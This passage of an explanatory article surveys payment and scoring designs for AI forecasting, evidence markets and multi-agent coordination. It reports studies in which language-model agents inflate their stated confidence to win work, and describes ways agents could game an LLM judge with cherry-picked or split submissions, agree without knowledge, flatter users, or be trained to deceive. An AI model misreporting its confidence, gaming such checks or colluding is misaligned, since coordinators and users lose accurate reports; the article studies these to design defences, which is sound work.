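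The sponsor's maximum loss is the same as in an ordinary LMSR. When the payoffs are summed, each trader's second term cancels the previous trader's first, leaving only the opening and closing terms. With n possible outcomes and equal opening probabilities, the sponsor can lose at most β₀ · ln n, where β₀ is the opening value of β. For a yes-or-no question with β₀ = 100, the limit is about $69, including all payments for evidence.

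Each payment for evidence therefore uses up subsidy that would have rewarded later forecasts, and it makes the price cheaper to move. In the version of the design where traders buy contracts, moving a price from 0.50 to 0.60 costs $22.31 when β is 100 and $2.23 when it is 10. New evidence can also move the price before anyone trades. If the price is 0.70 and accepted evidence halves β, the price jumps to 0.84, even if the evidence was against the event.

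### What "approximately truthful" means

For a question settled by an outside event, such as an election, Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader does best by reporting their true belief and submitting all their evidence. The proof allows for traders who might withhold genuine evidence but not for those who invent it, and it assumes that evidence costs nothing to find.

The market can also settle questions that have no outside answer, such as which of two AI models is better at a task. In that case, traders submit test questions, and the market closes once it has K of them. If model i answers a fraction θᵢ of them correctly, the market picks it as the winner with a probability proportional to e^(θᵢ/τ), where τ controls how random the choice is.

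Traders in this market can influence the result by withholding test questions that their favourite model fails. The design is approximately truthful, meaning that a trader can gain at most a small amount, ε, by withholding questions instead of submitting them all. A trader who holds m of the K questions can shift the winning probabilities by at most m/(τK) in total, which is 0.01 for ten questions out of 1,000 and τ = 1. With β₀ = 100 and two models, the proof then limits the worst-case gain to about $7, which isn't negligible in a market where the sponsor can lose at most $69.

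Raising τ tightens the limit but makes the result more random. If one model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the other 60%, the better model wins 95% of the time with τ = 0.1 but only 57% with τ = 1. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and read the scores directly, since the payments are meant to bring in the evidence.

The limit is also much weaker for an agent that can write thousands of test questions. An agent that supplies half of the questions can shift the probabilities by up to 0.5 with τ = 1, and it can submit its questions from many accounts so that the sponsor underestimates its share.

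### How worthless evidence could pass

This approach depends on measuring the quality of evidence, which Hossain and colleagues do with a language model. The model should give no credit for evidence that is irrelevant, false or already submitted.

For questions without an outside answer, the model accepts or rejects each submission and explains why. Other traders can then bid to challenge the decision by putting up a stake. The winning bidder writes a counter-argument, and the same model decides again. A successful challenger gets the stake back with a small reward, while an unsuccessful one loses it. If the stake is $50 and the reward $5, a challenge is worthwhile only for a trader at least 91% sure of winning, so junk submissions may go unchallenged. Whoever submitted the junk loses nothing in the basic design, although Hossain and colleagues suggest requiring a stake from submitters too.

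An accepted test question gets a score equal to the number of models that fail it divided by the number that pass. With five models, a question that only one answers correctly scores 4, and one that all five answer correctly scores 0. An agent could generate thousands of obscure questions, try them on the models privately and submit only those that its favourite model alone happens to get right. Each question could be relevant, correct and new, but together they would provide little evidence of which model is better at the task.

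For questions with an outside answer, the model outputs probabilities before and after reading the evidence. The quality is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far the probabilities moved and is never negative. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 scores 0.020, and moving back scores another 0.020. An agent with two articles that cancel out would earn nothing by submitting them together, but it gets paid twice if it submits them one at a time, which is the same free round trip as before with evidence in place of contracts.

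Random variation in the model's answers has a similar effect. If its probability drifts from 0.45 to 0.55 after an irrelevant article, the article scores 0.020, the same as real evidence that moves it from 0.50 to 0.60. Averaging several answers and ignoring small movements would help.

The condition for trading rewards also applies to rewards for evidence. If 2% of an agent's worthless submissions pass and each pass earns $1, the agent makes money whenever a submission costs less than two cents. A fee or a forfeitable stake on each submission could raise that cost, but it would also deter honest contributors who aren't sure the judge will recognise what they have found. Hossain and colleagues say that making the verification safe for a real-money market is an open problem.

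## Scores that need audits or other agents' reports

An evidence market needs a judge for every submission. A company that runs several AI agents can avoid most of that judging by asking each agent how likely its contribution is to be useful, then using only the most promising contributions. But the agents' forecasts then determine which of them get work, and an ordinary score doesn't give them enough incentive to forecast honestly.

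### A forecast that wins the job

Suppose a coordinator asks two agents to find a document and will choose only one of them. Agent A believes its document has a 60% chance of being relevant, and Agent B reports 65%. Being chosen is worth $1 to A, and the coordinator also pays each agent $1 × (1 − Brier score). If A reports 60%, the coordinator chooses B and A expects 76 cents. If A reports 66%, its expected score payment falls by about a third of a cent, but the coordinator chooses A, which then expects $1.76 in total.

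In general, A gains by adding d to its report whenever that wins the job and

b > η · d²

where b is the value of the job and η is what the coordinator pays per point of Brier score. To keep A honest here, the coordinator would have to pay more than $278 per point. If B had reported 0.61, A could win with 0.62, and the figure would be $2,500. An outside interest that grows smoothly with the report causes a bias that higher accuracy stakes can shrink. With a cutoff, a tiny exaggeration can earn the whole dollar.

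In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models exploit this. Six agents (two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) competed for two places on each of 200 web search tasks. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution and its initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payment rules.

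| What the prompt offered | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit for getting a place | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit and a Brier-type score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

This is direct evidence that language models misreport when a payment gives them a reason to, although the payment existed only in the prompt. The measure of belief is rough, because even with no payment offered, the second answer differed from the initial confidence by 0.185 on average.

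### Taking back the gain

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out a remedy for human experts. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain exceeds a threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it.

If the kickback is $20, the mayor can deduct $20 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall. The two amounts cancel, leaving only the score for accuracy. Boutilier proved that a payment rule makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy only if it equals a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The score also has to be high enough that the forecaster agrees to take part.

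The mayor has to know how large the kickback is. If it is really $21 and accuracy pays $100 per Brier point, the remaining dollar makes it worthwhile for the forecaster to exaggerate by up to 0.10. The harm is limited because the forecaster gains only by crossing the threshold, and near the threshold the mayor hardly cares which venue she uses.

The mayor will find out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. But a coordinator normally learns nothing about the documents it rejected, so it can't score forecasts about those documents unless somebody checks them.

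### Random audits and a charge for displacing others

Zhou and colleagues' method, audited pivot scoring, checks each agent's contribution with a fixed probability ε, whether or not the coordinator used it. The agent receives

payment = −G − c + (z/ε) · (x · y + η · S)

Here G is the benefit of getting a place, which the coordinator takes back as Boutilier proposed, and x is the value of the agent's place, or 0 if it didn't get one. S is 1 minus the Brier score, y is 1 if the agent's contribution was relevant and 0 if not, and z is 1 if the coordinator audits the agent and 0 if not.

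Dividing by ε makes up for the missed audits. With a 10% audit rate, an agent collects ten times its score a tenth of the time. The chance of an audit doesn't depend on the report, so an agent can't avoid a check by changing its forecast. (An audit needs something to check, though. It can establish whether an unused document was relevant, but not whether a product that never launched would have sold.)

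The charge c is the value the other agents lose, according to their own reports, when this agent takes a place. If A takes the job from B, A is charged 65 cents but earns an average credit of only 60 cents for its document. A therefore loses 5 cents on average by taking a job that B would probably do better.

| Payment rule | A expects if it reports 0.60 | A expects if it reports 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
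| Job benefit and Brier-type score | $0.760 | $1.756 |
| The same, with the benefit deducted | $0.760 | $0.756 |
| Audited pivot scoring | $0.760 | $0.706 |

Zhou and colleagues prove that under their rule an honest report has a higher expected payoff than a false one, whatever the other agents report. The proof assumes that agents are indifferent to risk, care only about the current round, and finish their contributions before reporting, and that the coordinator knows the benefit exactly. They acknowledge that deducting the benefit and adding a proper score gives the same guarantee without the pivot charge. The charge increases the loss from a false report that changes who gets the work, which should help when agents calculate their payoffs imprecisely.

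In a second experiment, a tool showed each model the expected payoff of every report it could make, and the model then chose one.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same agents chosen, in the same order, as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job benefit and Brier-type score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| The same, with the benefit deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
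| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the Brier-type score, more agents crossed the cutoff with the tool than without it, so showing models their payoffs seems to have made them better at exploiting a bad rule. The simpler deduction matched the honest choice of agents more often than audited pivot scoring did. The researchers didn't test either corrected rule without the tool, so it isn't clear that models would respond to the formulas unaided.

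The pivot charge's advantage appeared when a program replaced the models and chose the best-paying report using slightly wrong payoff estimates. The program's errors changed who got the work 18.6% of the time with the deduction alone and 11.2% of the time with the pivot charge.

Auditing only a few contributions makes payments erratic. Compared with full auditing, a 10% audit rate made payment variance 15 times as high on the search tasks and 30 times as high in a second test on database faults. In just over half of the rounds, the coordinator audited nobody. An agent that beats a rival's report of 0.50 pays the 50-cent charge every time but collects its credit and score in only one round in ten. Its owner may reasonably decline to take part, even if the average payment is attractive.

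A bigger weakness is that the coordinator must know the benefit exactly. When the coordinator's estimate was right, the program's reports led to the same choice of agents as honest reports would 100% of the time. When the estimate was off by 5%, they did so only 46.5% of the time with the pivot charge and about 15% without it. Getting the work may also bring an outside owner benefits the coordinator can't see, such as a new client or access to data. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such benefits or collusion.

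### Paying for agreement with a peer

Sometimes nobody will ever check the answer. For example, a company might want to know which of a thousand research reports contain a serious error, but have no time to read them. In such cases, peer prediction can pay an agent according to how well its answer predicts another agent's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) credits the method to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser.

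Suppose half of the reports contain an error, and an agent that reads one reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If it finds an error, the chance that a second reader will also find one is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the first agent finds no error, the chance that the second agent will say "error" is 0.32. The payer treats the first agent's answer of "error" as a forecast of 0.68 that the second agent will say "error", and "no error" as a forecast of 0.32. It then pays the first agent $1 × (1 − Brier score). If the second agent is honest, a first agent that has found an error can expect 78 cents for reporting it and 65 cents for denying it.

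But if every agent says "error" without reading anything, each earns 90 cents, and an agent that switched to "no error" alone would earn only 54. The method therefore gives agents a reason to be honest when the others are honest, but they earn more if they all say "error" without reading.

### Bayesian truth serum

The payer in that example also has to know the probabilities 0.68 and 0.32. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets this information from the agents. Each agent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The answer then earns

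ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the agents' predictions. An answer earns a positive score when it is more common than the group expected. A second score rewards agents for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a report contains an error and 80% of a large group of agents say so. Those agents predict that 68% of the group will say "error", while the rest predict that 32% will.

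| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 80% | 58% | +0.31 |
| No error | 20% | 37% | −0.62 |

An agent that has found an error considers this table 80% likely to apply and its mirror image 20% likely. It expects a score of +0.13 from an honest answer and −0.43 from a false one. A minority answer can also earn a positive score. For example, an answer given by 30% of the group earns 0.69 if its predicted share was 15%.

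If every agent says "error" and predicts that all the others will too, the score is ln 1, which is zero. When the two scores have equal weight, the group's total is always zero, so an owner who controls the whole group can't raise its pay by coordinating the answers or by having the agents read the reports. If reading costs anything, the owner makes more money by having the agents skip it.

### Training a model not to flatter

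Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, to stop changing its answers to match the user's opinion. Each of the 800 true-or-false questions came with a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would say "true". The reward came only from comparing the 64 responses, without using the correct answers.

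A response that simply repeats the user's opinion doesn't reflect what the model otherwise believes. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that such a response earns less on average than an honest one when the group is large and its predictions are accurate. They don't prove that training will remove this flattery.

With the truth serum, the share of answers that changed when the researchers added a user's opinion fell from 23% to 4% on 100 test questions, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the right answers gave almost the same result, with 5% of answers changing. An older method that trains on synthetic examples with known answers reached 1% with about an eightieth of the computing power, so the truth serum is mainly of interest where known answers are scarce.

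Other models benefited less. With the ordinary prompt, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 changed their answers about as often as before. Phi-3 improved by nine points, but its later versions had learned to give the same answer with and without the opinion, so the researchers had to use the correct answers to pick a good version. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

It is also unclear why the method worked. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions, which gives the model no direct reason to prefer one answer over another, still cut the share of changed answers by 14 points. They note that the reward favours what the model believes, so it would preserve a mistaken belief.

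### Agreement without knowledge

The main objection to these methods is that agents can agree without knowing anything. In one of Mytsyk and colleagues' own runs, which rewarded only the answers and ignored the accuracy of the predictions, the model settled on a single answer and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Once all 64 responses are identical, they all get the same reward, which gives further training no basis for correcting the model.

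Paying for agreement would also reward shared errors. Copies of one model can agree on a wrong answer without coordinating, because they tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the simulated prediction markets. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models reached confident agreement on false claims when they exchanged views in a group.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on dishonest language models. In their version, a separate "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model earns the logarithm of the later estimate divided by the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 2% to 6%, it earns ln 3, or 1.10. Training with this reward restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when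 the researchers trained it to deceive, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

The scores favoured honesty less reliably when more agents were deceptive. In groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer itself.

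### Penalties, mixed models and checked questions

A payer can try to make uninformative agreement worthless, as the truth serum does by scoring it zero, but Mytsyk and colleagues' failed run shows that training can still produce it. Of the four payment rules they compared, the truth serum and one other pay more for rarer answers, and these two cut the share of changed answers by 15 and 19 percentage points. The other two produced no significant reduction, although their proofs of honesty hold even for small groups. The premium for rare answers may explain the difference, but the unsuccessful rules also compared each response with only two others, which makes their rewards noisier.

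Another penalty subtracts the rate at which two agents agree on different questions from the rate at which they agree on the same question. Agents that always say "error" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. The honest readers in the earlier example agree 68% of the time on the same report and 50% of the time on different reports, which leaves 18 points. This penalty doesn't catch shared mistakes. If two copies misread the same misleading passages, they agree more often on the same report than on different ones, as informed readers would.

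Using different models should make shared mistakes rarer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) chose among 12 answers from one strong model by how well other models agreed with them. On seven benchmarks, this scored 0.5 to 20 percentage points higher than picking the strong model's most common answer.

Mixing models helps only to a point, because different models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Mixing may therefore help less as models improve.

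*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. That figure exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so even two perfectly informed forecasters would have matching errors whenever chance decided the event. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

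Checking a few answers works against both empty agreement and shared mistakes. Suppose experts check a random tenth of the research reports, and the payer gives a bonus for each correct verdict on those. If all the other agents automatically say "error", an agent that has read a report and found nothing wrong gives up 36 cents by saying so. But "no error" is right 80% of the time and "error" only 20%, so honesty earns the agent more if the bonus is above $6. The agents must not be able to tell which reports the experts will check.

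Questions with known answers can also show whether a scoring method works. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, peer prediction scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and at −0.16 when it had seven billion, so with the larger expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. They recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to choose the expert. Kim and colleagues similarly advise using known answers to check any model that judges others, because such judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company.

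The checked questions need to resemble the ones the payer cares about. Qiu and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematics topics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A payer who tested the method only on mathematics could reward wrong answers about the news.
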